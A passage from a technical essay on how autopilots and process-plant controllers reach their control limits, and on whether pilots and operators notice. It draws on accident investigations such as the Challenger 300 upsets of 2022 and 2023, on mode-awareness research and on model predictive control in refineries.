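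The accident of 27 July 2022 can therefore be used to test the claim that such a display is enough. According to RecallCheck's *BOMBARDIER INC BD-100-1A10*, a web page that reproduces the NTSB's record, the aircraft left San Francisco at 12:30:51 with two pilots and a cabin attendant. The captain said that "AP STAB TRIM FAIL" appeared as they climbed through 20,000 feet, and that "AP HOLDING NOSE DOWN" followed while he was looking at a checklist. He took the controls from the second pilot and was about to switch off the autopilot when, he said, it "disconnected on its own".

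The nose rose at once. In less than a second, the load in the aircraft went from 1 g (normal weight) to 2.2 g. Within the next second it fell to −0.4 g, enough to lift an unbelted person off the floor, then rose to 2.1 g. The cabin attendant, who was not in her seat, was seriously hurt. The pilots regained control and flew back by hand.

The autopilot had been holding the elevator nose-down against a stabilizer that was set too far nose-up. When the autopilot released the elevator, it moved back towards neutral and left the stabilizer's push unopposed. The recorder data fit this explanation, since the pilots trimmed nose-down seven times in the following minute. The limit was in the trim, whose automatic part had no authority left, although the elevator never ran out of travel.

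How much warning the crew had is hard to establish, because the flight recorder stores that a caution appeared but not which one. In the NTSB's timeline, the only caution signals before the upset came at 12:32:24 and 12:32:38, just after the crew engaged the autopilot at about 4,300 feet. If those were the two messages, the crew had four minutes of warning, but they had far less if the captain remembered correctly. Bombardier's analysis supports an early start, at least for the trim failure. Bombardier concluded that the crew had probably engaged the autopilot with the aircraft already out of trim, which triggered an internal monitor that switched off the automatic trim.

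### Whether the messages were enough

The messages appeared before the upset and identified the failed function and the direction of the load. The checklists for both messages included a warning that the control force would change abruptly when the autopilot disconnected, and instructions to turn the seat-belt sign on, hold the controls firmly and disconnect with the switch on the wheel. The aircraft still went out of control for several seconds, even though on-screen text could probably not have given the crew much more information.

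Even so, the case is a less clean test than it looks, because the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the event and nobody knows how much of the checklist the crew completed. The reason for the disconnection is also unknown. The maintenance computer had logged no fault that would have caused it. According to AIN's *Cabin Crewmember Injured after Challenger 300 Autopilot Disconnect* (2025), a news report on the final findings, the NTSB thought an inadvertent input by a pilot most likely. If so, the captain may have been seconds away from the correct response. The messages may also have helped, because they were the reason he had taken control. But the attendant was still not seated, and the NTSB found no indication that either pilot had told her to sit down.

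After the "holding" message appears, the autopilot stays engaged however far out of trim the aircraft gets, so the flight remains smooth and nothing seems urgent. In certification flights, Bombardier had shown that a pilot could disconnect safely as soon as the message appeared, with no oscillation and little force on the controls. If the crew waits and the aircraft goes further out of trim, disconnecting can cause severe oscillation. The message does not show how far past the threshold the load has gone. It describes what the autopilot is doing, so the pilot has to work out that the aircraft will move the opposite way when that action stops. The crew also cannot count on restoring automatic trim first, because most of the monitors that can switch it off reset only when the autopilot disconnects.

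A second Challenger 300 accident better shows the value of acting early. On 3 March 2023 a crew left Keene, New Hampshire, after aborting an earlier take-off. During the aborted take-off, one airspeed display had reached 104 knots and the other 2, because a cover was still on one of the speed probes. According to *The zero-knots perspective*, by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the mismatch registered a fault in the trim control unit, which disabled the autopilot's trim function for the flight that followed.

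The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a climb in which the crew engaged the autopilot three times, each time setting off an immediate caution. The first two engagements ended when a pilot used the manual trim, which disconnects the autopilot, and the aircraft made only small pitch oscillations. The third lasted from 6,230 to 22,780 feet, while the speed rose from 238 to 274 knots. The crew remembered seeing both "AP STAB TRIM FAIL" and "AP HOLDING NOSE DOWN". They opened a checklist for a different trim failure, and its first step, turning off the stabilizer trim switch, disconnected the autopilot. The loads reached +3.8 g, −2.3 g and +4.2 g, and a passenger died of her injuries.

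The pilots, aircraft and fault were the same in the harmless disconnections and the fatal one. The main differences were how long the autopilot had been compensating and how much the speed had changed in that time. This was a single flight rather than an experiment, but the result agrees with Bombardier's tests. The captain expected the autopilot to disconnect and had his left hand on the controls and his right hand guarding them, so simple inattention did not cause the upset. The final NTSB report, as FlightGlobal quotes it, lists the probe cover, the decision to depart and the wrong checklist as causes. According to AIN (2024), the report also attributed the passenger's injuries to oscillations that the pilot's control inputs caused after the disconnection.

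An earlier message on that flight had failed in a simpler way, by not showing the crew how serious the fault was. Before the second take-off, the display showed "RUDDER LIMITER FAULT" as an advisory, the lowest grade, below caution and warning. The crew took the grade as a measure of the fault's seriousness and continued. The NTSB's final report treated the message as one that ruled out departure.

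The Challenger events show that announcing a limit does not always solve the problem. They are still consistent with a weaker claim, that an early message can make a limit harmless if the crew knows what will happen when the autopilot disconnects and acts before the load grows much further.

### The events side by side

The times in the last column start from different moments, because the records do not fix the same moment in every case.

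| Event | Limit and how the automation reached it | Shown or felt | When the crew learned | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya, 1994 | Stabilizer fully nose-up; autopilot trimmed against the pilot's push | Heavy wheel; indicators out of view; no sound | Felt the force early, never identified the stabilizer | About 70 s from limit to impact |
| Comair 3272, 1997 | Roll correction too weak; autopilot countered the effects of ice | Wheel turning right; no alert | At disconnection | Seconds, from 4,000 ft |
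| XL Airways 888T, 2008 | Stabilizer near its nose-up stop; automatic trim followed the falling speed | Message to trim by hand | No sign that they understood the trim | About 60 s from stall warning to impact |
| Sriwijaya 182, 2021 | Roll correction too weak; autopilot opposed uneven thrust | Wheel to the right, open to misreading; no alert for the autopilot's effort | Around disconnection | About 25 s from disconnection to end of recording |
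| Challenger 300, 2022 | Automatic trim disabled; elevator carried the load alone | Two cautions, with direction of load | Before disconnection | Unclear, up to 4 min before the upset |

The crews at Nagoya and on Comair 3272 and Sriwijaya 182 had no dedicated signal of the growing load, only an ambiguous physical cue in the control wheel. The crew of XL Airways 888T had a message that did not state the consequence. The Challenger's messages were clearer, but the consequence was written in a checklist that the pilots had to find and read while the load might still be growing.

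The table also suggests that height matters about as much as warning. The Challenger crew had about 20,000 feet in which to recover from several violent oscillations. If the same upset had happened at the height where the Nagoya stabilizer reached its stop, the crew would have had much less room to recover, and the messages would probably be judged much more harshly.

### What investigators asked for and what changed

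Three similar incidents preceded the Nagoya accident, and the official responses to them were slow and narrow. In March 1985 the crew of an A300 pushed against an autopilot that was holding an altitude, and the stabilizer ran to its nose-up limit. The aircraft pitched up to 24° before the crew recovered. Airbus then designed a change, approved in 1988, that disconnects the autopilot when a pilot pushes hard enough, but the change did not cover go-around mode or the last part of an automatic landing. The next two incidents, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, both happened in go-around mode.

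In June 1993 Airbus extended the autopilot disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet and classed the change as "recommended". China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight control computer next needed repair, but none needed repair in the ten months before the accident. The commission did not blame the delay on carelessness alone, because Airbus had not explained the technical background clearly and the French authority had not made the change compulsory. Norman expected something close to this from monitors written for one anomaly at a time.

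After the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA for training on the danger of pushing against an engaged autopilot, for an autopilot that pilots could disconnect this way at any height and in any mode, and for a noticeable alert whenever the stabilizer moves. The Japanese commission wanted Airbus to study an alert for a stabilizer that is near an out-of-trim position or has been moving for longer than a certain time. The time limit might have avoided the complaint that led to the original whooler being silenced, because short trim movements would not set off the alert.

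The FAA gave operators 60 days from November 1994 to modify the computers so that the autopilot would disconnect, where France had allowed 24 months. None of the measures that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed in July 1996 restored or replaced the trim warning. Disconnecting the autopilot is arguably a stronger fix than a warning, since it stops the conflict without relying on anyone to notice it. But the aircraft keeps whatever trim it has when the autopilot disconnects, and the commission pointed out that the conflict could still occur below 400 feet.

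The FAA also set up a team in 1994 to examine how crews and cockpit automation work together. Its 1996 report listed interactions between pilot and autopilot that create hazardous out-of-trim conditions, and it did not limit the problem to a single type of aircraft.

For Comair 3272, the NTSB mainly blamed the FAA's certification standards for icing and the lack of minimum speeds. It recommended, among other things, an aural warning when an aircraft's bank or pitch exceeds the maximum its autopilot can command. This warning would have sounded during the roll, before the autopilot disconnected automatically at 45°, and could have given the pilots a few more seconds. But it would respond to the aircraft's attitude rather than to how hard the autopilot was working, so masking would still delay it. The current US airworthiness rule for autopilots came later.

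The BEA recommended that the European regulator study better warnings, or better training, for the moment when flight controls switch to a different set of rules, so that pilots understand the immediate consequences. The "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" message did not explain those consequences. After Sriwijaya 182, the KNKT was mostly concerned with maintenance, crew monitoring, and upset recovery training.

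The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier, Inc., Airplanes* (2023) responded to several unexpected pitch upsets on the Challenger after autopilot disconnection. The pilots had climbed by holding the elevator without trimming, although the manual trim worked, and had then engaged the autopilot. The directive required operators of 338 US aircraft to add a caution to the flight manual telling crews to minimize changes of speed and configuration when out of trim. The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft.

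Bombardier had issued that manual revision on 14 June 2022. The quick-reference handbook on the San Francisco aircraft carried the same date and the same caution, six weeks before the upset. The mandatory remedy had therefore already failed to prevent an injury, or at least the crew had not managed to apply it in time. Making it compulsory would help crews who still had the older text, but it would not change the elevator's release at disconnection or add the missing indication of how far the load had grown.

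### The flights that never became cases

All five events are in the record because someone was hurt. Investigators don't examine cases where an autopilot runs out of authority in ice and the aircraft then flies into warmer air without the crew ever learning that anything happened. Accident reports can therefore show that an unannounced limit contributed to a crash, but not how often such limits lead to one.

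The same gap affects the judgement on messages. In an invented example, 1,000 flights a year reach a trim limit with a message and 1,000 without, and 2 of the flights with a message and 10 of those without end in an upset. The files would cover the 12 upsets, including the 2 that occurred despite a message, but not the 998 flights on which a message appeared and no upset followed. Even the full counts would need careful interpretation, because aircraft with such messages also differ from those without in age, design and crew training.

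Some of the harmless cases are on record. The A300 incident of 1985 ended in a safe recovery, partly because a change of autopilot mode let the trim run back nose-down. The first two disconnections on the 2023 Challenger flight are known only because the third killed a passenger. A June 2022 directive was also based on events in service, in which Challenger pilots' nose-up trim commands moved the stabilizer nose-down. In some of these events, according to the directive as quoted by AIN (2023), the stabilizer reached its full nose-down position before the crew recognized the problem.

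Routine flight data would be a better source. Bombardier could not reproduce the two San Francisco messages in numerous test flights, but it found several occurrences of "AP STAB TRIM FAIL" in data from a newer aircraft's health-monitoring system, which records far more than an accident recorder does. It used those occurrences to work out the likely cause of one accident. Such data from a whole fleet could show how often the message appears, how long crews wait before they disconnect the autopilot, and how many of those disconnections are uneventful.

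## Mode awareness, and why a limit is not a mode

At Nagoya, the captain of China Airlines Flight 140 read the mode display aloud twice, but he did not know the stabilizer's position. A pilot can know an autopilot's mode without knowing how much control it has left. Researchers have used surveys, simulators and eye tracking to study how well pilots keep track of modes. Their results are useful here but should be applied with care, because most of the studies never brought an autopilot to its limit.

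### How a cockpit announces modes

Pilots choose an autopilot's modes on a panel of buttons and knobs but read the active modes elsewhere, usually on the primary flight display, the screen with the artificial horizon, speed and altitude. On a Boeing 747-400, the modes appear as a row of short labels across the top of this display, one each for the automatic throttle, roll and pitch. If the row shows SPD, LOC, G/S, the throttle is holding a speed while the autopilot follows one radio beam (the localizer) towards the runway and another (the glideslope) down to it.

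A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. Manufacturers use different names for similar modes. "Open descent" on an Airbus A320 works much like "flight level change" on a Boeing. In both, the thrust stays at a fixed value and the autopilot holds the chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose.

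A mode can change when a pilot presses a button or when the aircraft reaches a target. An aircraft climbing to 10,000 feet enters an altitude-capture mode shortly before it gets there, and then altitude hold, without anyone touching the controls. Some autopilots also change mode to protect the aircraft, for example when its speed leaves a permitted range. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the report of the team that the FAA set up after Nagoya, calls these changes indirect. It found that pilots are more likely to miss them or be confused by them, because the pilots have done nothing at that moment to make them expect a change.

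When a mode label changes, many displays draw a box around the new label or flash it for a few seconds. The FAA team thought pilots could easily miss this unless they were looking at the display, and with the autopilot on they often aren't. Some pilots look instead at the selection panel, where the buttons on some aircraft light up even if the mode has not engaged.

Someone suggested that the team stop displaying brief transitional modes such as altitude capture, because they need no pilot action. The team disagreed, partly because the same pilot action can have a different effect during those few seconds.

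### Mode error and automation surprise

An aircraft crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after its autopilot changed mode and the crew did not notice in time. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a collection of the authors' studies for NASA, describes how a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because the autopilot was already capturing that target, the new selection switched it to open descent. The engines went to idle, and the autopilot could hold the selected speed only by descending steeply. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

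A *mode error* occurs when someone acts in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. One aircraft that Sarter and Woods discuss has a single display for setting either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. The setting for 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as the setting for 2.5°. At 140 knots, a 2.5° descent is only about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who tries to set that angle while in vertical speed mode descends about four times as fast as intended.

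Pilots have made this mistake in service. On approaches to Gatwick in July 1988 and San Diego in June 1990, crews intended a 3° descent but had the autopilot in vertical-speed mode. Both aircraft went well below their intended path before the pilots recovered, at Gatwick after a ground-proximity warning. The FAA team reports that some people believe the similar displays also played a major role in the crash of an Air Inter A320 at Strasbourg in 1992.

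Early research on mode error dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. A modern autopilot can fly most of a trip and change modes on its own, so a pilot can also err by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods therefore shifted the emphasis to mode awareness, which they define as the ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of automated systems. When mode awareness fails, the result is often an *automation surprise*, in which a system working as designed does something the crew did not expect. Earl Wiener surveyed airline pilots in the 1980s and found that they commonly asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

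### What pilots knew about their own autopilot

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times when the automation had surprised them. The 135 replies included 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most of these involved vertical-speed mode, in which the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. If that rate is so high that the airspeed leaves its target range, the 737-300's autopilot switches to level-change mode, and the rate may change dramatically without any action by the crew.

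Only 15% of the pilots replied, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a short news item, cites a survey of 145 airline pilots, who reported an average of two mode confusions each per year. This is only a rough estimate, because pilots cannot report confusions they never noticed.

Sarter and Woods studied 20 airline pilots in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, with an average of about 1,000 hours in modern cockpits, and six were just finishing their training for it. Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers built problems into the flight and asked the pilots questions during its quieter phases.

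Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. Three of these pilots realized what they had missed when the researchers asked about it directly. Of the four who included the step, one thought it was standard procedure but did not know the reason for it.

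The pilots had similar trouble predicting the mode labels. Only five expected both main autothrottle labels that appear during the take-off roll. When the researchers asked how to leave approach mode if air traffic control ordered a sudden turn and change of altitude, seven knew no way to do it and only three knew all three ways.

The question most relevant to limits was how the autopilot responds if a pilot in vertical-speed mode commands a climb too steep for the aircraft. Eleven of the 20 participants (all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots) could not answer it correctly.

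These questions tested what pilots knew, not what they would have done. A pilot who forgot the autothrottle in conversation might still have felt the levers move and held them back. Other pilots could explain the autothrottle correctly afterwards but had failed to use that knowledge when they needed it.

The pilots also seem to have overestimated their own knowledge. In Wiener's survey, about a fifth of the pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that they still did not understand some of its modes and features. Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator than such surveys had led them to expect, and one participant told them, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine flights rarely correct this overestimate, because pilots can manage with a few familiar modes and seldom meet situations that would expose the gaps in their knowledge.

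### Where pilots look

A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots to find out whether pilots look at the mode labels at all. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the study's design before the team had analysed the data. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew a one-hour simulator trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. The team falsified a mode label at three points, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot would notice.

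The team reported in 2007 that the pilots monitored basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. The pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. According to the 2004 report by Boeing researchers in AeroSafety World, 30% to 40% of mode changes go undetected, even though a green box appears around each new label.

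A 2006 paper by Björklund and colleagues also used eye tracking to study mode awareness. The crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the labels. This fits the 747 results but suggests a more favourable reading of them, because a pilot who has just selected a new heading and sees the aircraft turn towards it has good evidence of the mode without looking at the label.

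The share of labels that pilots look at is therefore an imperfect measure of mode awareness. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots may look at an indication without understanding it, and may be aware of information they did not look at. Falsifying a label partly avoids this problem, because a pilot who infers the mode correctly from the aircraft's behaviour should notice the false label if he reads it.

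A second pilot may help less than expected. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and suggested that poor monitoring may arise because both pilots monitor in parallel. If each pilot missed 35% of label changes, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same change about 12% of the time. The figure would stay at 35% if they always looked at the same instruments at the same moments.

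In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (2007) asked 12 airline pilots to fly simulator approaches in flight-path-angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly engaged vertical-speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had deviated significantly from the glide path.

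With so few pilots, the true rate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 98%). Still, it is striking that so many missed an error that nothing was masking. The autopilot was causing the deviation, and both the descent rate and the path were available on the displays. When an autopilot is cancelling out a disturbance, the pilot has much less to see.

### A correct label on a failing climb

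In all these studies, the pilot had to know which goal the autopilot was pursuing. In a limit state, the pilot must instead know whether the autopilot can still achieve that goal, and the mode label is the same either way.

Vertical-speed mode shows the difference well. Suppose an aircraft is flying at a true airspeed of 400 knots and the pilot selects a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. The engines are already at maximum climb thrust, which is enough for only 1,000 feet per minute at a steady speed. The autopilot can still deliver the selected climb for a while by raising the nose and converting speed into height. If the excess power stays constant, the speed changes at

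$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{g\,(w_s - w_c)}{V}$$

where *V* is the speed, *g* the acceleration of gravity, *w_s* the climb rate the engines can sustain and *w_c* the climb rate the pilot selected. The aircraft is short by 500 feet per minute, or 2.54 m/s, and at first this costs it about 14 knots per minute.

| Time | Pitch label | Climb rate | Height gained | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | V/S | 1,500 ft/min | 0 ft | 400 kt |
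| 1 min | V/S | 1,500 ft/min | 1,500 ft | 386 kt |
| 2 min | V/S | 1,500 ft/min | 3,000 ft | 371 kt |
| 4 min | V/S | 1,500 ft/min | 6,000 ft | 339 kt |

The label and the climb rate are correct throughout, but the aircraft cannot sustain this climb. A real aircraft would probably lose speed faster, since its engines produce less thrust as it climbs and its drag eventually increases as it slows. If the autothrottle is on, its label may also still read SPD. This is correct because the autothrottle is set to hold the speed, but it has no more thrust to add.

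The FAA team reported that many autopilots have no low-speed protection in any of their vertical modes. It named vertical-speed mode as one of the features that can make a dangerous loss of speed harder to recognize. Aircraft must have a stall warning, but the team cautioned that an aircraft may already be in a hazardous state by the time the warning sounds.

If the pilot had selected level change instead, the autopilot would hold 400 knots and the climb would drop to 1,000 feet per minute, with the engines at the same limit. The mode determines whether speed or climb rate falls when thrust reaches its limit, so a pilot needs to know both the mode and the limit to predict what the aircraft will do.

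An aircraft can also lose speed because of a mode, without reaching a limit. *Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness* cites Asiana Airlines Flight 214, whose pilots misunderstood how the autothrottle worked on approach to San Francisco. The aircraft slowed and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Its engines had plenty of thrust in reserve, but the autothrottle was in a mode that did not control speed. The pilots could have restored the speed by pushing the thrust levers forward early enough. In the climb example, thrust is already at its maximum, so the pilot has to accept a lower climb rate.

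### Can a limit be made into a mode?

The distinction between a limit and a mode is less clear on the 737-300, where too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode makes the autopilot switch to level change. The designers have in effect turned the approach to a limit into a mode change. This is better than letting the speed decay, because the autopilot stops holding the climb rate and maintains the speed instead.

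The new label informs the pilot less well because it reads LVL CHG, just as it would if the pilot had selected that mode, and does not show that the old climb rate was too high. Pilots have to work this out from their knowledge of the autopilot, and more than half of those in the simulator study lacked that knowledge.

Some Boeing aircraft have a similar change during descent. The autopilot switches from VNAV PTH, in which it follows a programmed path, to VNAV SPD, in which it gives priority to speed. The FAA team described this as only a subtle change of label, although it means the aircraft will leave the path and probably miss its next altitude restriction.

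The distinction between modes and limits is more than a matter of naming, because a label is either on or off, while a control margin shrinks gradually. A designer could add a separate label for every limit, but each would show only when the controller had reached that limit. In the earlier heading example, a single label at the limit would have stayed off for the whole 100 seconds in which the autopilot used up its authority. Several labels for different amounts of effort would amount to a crude gauge, and they would add to a list of modes that many people in the industry told the FAA team was already too long.

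The FAA team treated masking as a separate problem from mode awareness, though it discussed both in the same chapter. Its examples of masking include Flight 006 and several upsets of Airbus A300-600s at high altitude. In those upsets, according to the flight computer's performance data, the aircraft could fly at an altitude very close to the onset of buffeting, the shaking that precedes a stall. When the aircraft met turbulence, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew with an aircraft out of trim and only marginally stable. A pilot who read every mode label correctly would still not have known how little margin there was.

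### Do missed modes imply missed limits?

Pilots miss many mode changes that the display announces, and they probably miss unannounced limits even more often, because masking hides much of the evidence they rely on. Drawing on research, incidents and accidents, the FAA team observed that crews tend to discover unexpected automation behaviour from what the aircraft does, such as a wrong speed or an unexpected movement of the controls, rather than from the automation displays.

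The inference is weaker for limits that affect something pilots watch anyway. The 747 pilots looked at basic flight parameters much more than at the labels, and in the vertical-speed example the airspeed starts to fall as soon as the selected climb exceeds what the engines can sustain. On Flight 006, the captain noticed the loss of speed but not the growing roll correction. Pilots may therefore notice an engine limit more readily than a mode change, but be much worse at noticing a limit in the ailerons or trim.

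The rate of missed mode changes may also exaggerate how inattentive pilots are. Most changes are routine, and a pilot loses nothing by missing the change from altitude capture to altitude hold. The same pilot might still notice a rare event with serious consequences, although Johnson and Pritchett's result is not encouraging.

Part of the 737 simulator study comes closer to a silent limit. At about 3,000 feet on the final descent, Sarter and Woods cut off the glideslope signal. The glideslope indicator and the steering guidance bars disappeared from the display, but the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. The researchers did not measure the delays precisely, and a lost signal is a failure rather than a limit state. The result is still relevant because the only sign of the lost capability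 was the missing symbols, and a silent limit may not remove any symbols from the display.

None of these studies compared how often pilots miss a limit with how often they miss a mode change. An experiment could have the same pilots fly two sets of simulator sessions, one in which the autopilot changes mode unexpectedly and one in which it slowly uses up its roll authority. The pilots would have the same time to act in both. Masked limits are plausibly harder to notice than mode changes, but without such a test nobody knows by how much.

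### Another label, or an alert

If pilots do miss limits in this way, adding another label to the row above the artificial horizon is a weak remedy, because pilots already look at this row too little and the new label would compete with the existing ones. Pilots rely little on the mode labels, even though these stay on after the box has gone. A limit label that stayed on for minutes would give pilots more chances to see it than a box that disappears after a few seconds, but they might still overlook it.

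An alert differs from a mode label. A label changes many times on a normal flight, usually without any need for action, so pilots learn that they can often ignore it. An alert can stay off unless something is wrong, and can use sound, colour and a fixed position to attract attention. The eye-tracking results on mode labels therefore do not show that pilots would miss a well-designed limit alert. The Challenger 300 crews of 2022 and 2023 remembered seeing the cautions about their autopilots, but then had difficulty working out what to do.

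Alerts can lose this advantage if there are too many. In 1996 the FAA team already thought that cockpit warnings had become too numerous and complex. It warned that crews have more trouble remembering what each distinctive warning means as the number of warnings grows, and that several at once can interfere with communication at a critical time.

Limit states are particularly hard to design alerts for because some of them are normal. An alert that sounded whenever the engines reached maximum climb thrust could go off on every climb in level change mode and would soon be a nuisance. In vertical-speed mode, however, the same thrust with a falling airspeed would deserve attention. A useful limit alert must therefore take account of the mode.

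Ackerman and colleagues propose a display for aircraft with envelope protection that marks the boundaries of safe flight directly on the instruments pilots already use, rather than relying on mode labels or alerts alone. Yellow bars on the pitch and bank scales show a soft limit, where the aircraft is approaching a loss of control, and a hard limit, which the protection system enforces. The bars move as flight conditions change, and the display also relates the limits to the pilot's control inputs. A pilot checking the bank angle would see how close it is to the limit without looking at a separate label.

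This puts the information where pilots already look. But the bars mark limits on the aircraft's state, and an autopilot can run out of aileron while the wings are level and far from any bank limit. The researchers were also only proposing the display and had not yet tested it with pilots.

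## Controllers at their limits in process plants and on ships

Operators of process plants can see a number on the screen for how hard each controller is working, which the crews of Flight 006 and Comair 3272 could not. They also have far more controllers to watch. According to Desborough and Miller of Honeywell, a refinery, chemical plant or paper mill typically has between 500 and 5,000 basic controllers.

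### Three numbers for each loop

The screen for a simple loop usually shows the measured value, the target and the controller's output, which is the valve opening it commands in percent. Suppose a controller holds a reactor at 80 °C by opening a cooling-water valve, and the cooling water slowly gets warmer. In the morning the operator reads 80, 80 and 55%. By the afternoon the readings are 80, 80 and 97%. The controller has kept the temperature steady, so only the output shows that it has little cooling left to add. If the output then reaches 100% and the temperature climbs to 84 °C, the operator can tell from the three readings that the controller has reached its limit, because the valve is fully open and the reactor still needs more cooling.

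The output can also mislead. It is normally the command rather than the valve's actual position, so a valve stuck at 60% may still appear as 100%. Engineers can also cap the output, say at 80%, and the controller then saturates while it seems to have a fifth of its range left. Similarly, the 747's control wheel seemed to have travel left at 22.9°, when the controller had reached its limit.

Many valves, such as a vent that opens only in a process upset, also stay at 0% or 100% for months in normal operation. An alarm on every valve at the end of its travel would mostly produce nuisance alerts.

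### The "limited" status in a cascade

Engineers often stack controllers in a *cascade*, in which the output of an upper controller is the target of a lower one. In a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, a temperature controller may set the target for a steam-flow controller. Because only the flow controller moves the valve, the temperature controller would wind up unless it received a signal that the valve had saturated.

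Plant control systems therefore send a status back up the cascade. In Foundation Fieldbus, a common standard for digital links between plant instruments, each value can be marked as limited high or limited low. When the steam valve is fully open, the flow controller returns "limited high", and the temperature controller stops raising the flow target, though it can still lower it. In a longer cascade, the status passes further up in the same way.

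This works well against windup, but it can make the limit harder to see. Suppose the fully open valve passes 40 tonnes of steam an hour and the column needs 44. Without the status, the temperature controller keeps raising the flow target to 50, 60 and higher, and the operator sees a large gap between the target and the measured 40. With the status, the target stops at about 40. The flow loop then appears almost on target, and the remaining signs of the limit are the 100% output and a low temperature, which may be on a different page of the display.

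The operator sees the status only if the supplier or the plant's engineers have put it on the screen, as with the saturation signal in the anti-windup scheme.

### A controller that seeks out its limits

In refineries and petrochemical plants, another controller often sets many of these loops' targets at once, using *model predictive control* (MPC). It predicts several quantities together from a mathematical model of the process. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, describes one such controller at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia. Its model has 44 inputs and 64 *results* that the controller has to keep within limits. The inputs include the *handles* that the controller can move and some disturbances that it can only measure.

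In each cycle, the controller takes measurements from the plant, uses them to correct its predictions, and works out where each result will settle. An optimiser then chooses the cheapest or most profitable steady state within the limits. A second calculation plans a series of moves towards that state, with a penalty on large moves to avoid jolting the plant. The controller makes the first move, usually by changing the targets of the basic loops, and then repeats the cycle.

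The optimiser's problem is a *linear program*, which minimises a total cost that is proportional to each move:

$$\min \sum_i c_i\,\Delta m_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta y_j = \sum_i k_{ij}\,\Delta m_i$$

Here Δ*m* is the change in a handle, *c* is its cost per unit (negative if the move earns money), Δ*y* is the change in a result, and *k* is the gain, or how far one unit of the handle moves the result. Every handle and result has an upper and a lower limit. Because the cost is linear, going further in some direction always makes more money until a limit is reached, so the best solution lies at the limits.

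An example is a small column with two adjustable inputs, feed and steam, which affect the pressure drop across the column and the impurity of the product. All numbers are changes from a starting point, in arbitrary units. Each unit of feed earns 10, and each unit of steam costs 2. A unit of feed raises the pressure drop by 1 and the impurity by 0.5. A unit of steam raises the pressure drop by 1 but lowers the impurity by 1. The pressure drop may rise by at most 8 and the impurity by at most 1.

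| Situation | Feed | Steam | Pressure drop (max. 8) | Impurity (max. 1) | Free handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | both |
| Steam limited to 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | feed |
| The same, and a disturbance adds 0.5 impurity | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | feed |
| The same, but feed must stay at 4 or more | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | none |

In normal operation both results are at their limits, and nothing is wrong. The controller can still move feed and steam, and the extra impurity would cut the feed by only a third of a unit. If the steam is at its limit, the same disturbance cuts the feed by a full unit. When neither feed nor steam can move in the direction needed, the impurity goes over its limit.

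Checking whether any free handle can still move the threatened result is more useful than counting the variables at a limit. The count would not separate these cases, since it is two in each of the first three rows. A free handle does not help if its gain on that result is zero, so the operator needs to know the gains as well as the limits.

When no solution satisfies every limit, commercial packages keep the handles within their limits and stop holding some of the results within theirs, starting with the lowest-ranked. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes one way to set the ranking. Operators, engineers and managers agree how far each result would have to exceed its limit to be a crisis, and the optimiser uses those distances to compare violations. The controller keeps running after it has given up a result, so a controller that is on and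 making adjustments may not be keeping every result within its limits.

Running this close to the limits also makes it harder for an operator to take over. Elnawawi and colleagues say that people usually run a plant with a wider safety margin, and that a human operator would find it very difficult to hold a plant at 5 or 10 limits at once. But an operator who switches off the MPC takes over a plant in that state. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* adds that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move each handle, and that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations. Bainbridge raised the same concern about lost practice in 1983, when controllers were much simpler.

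### What operators could not see

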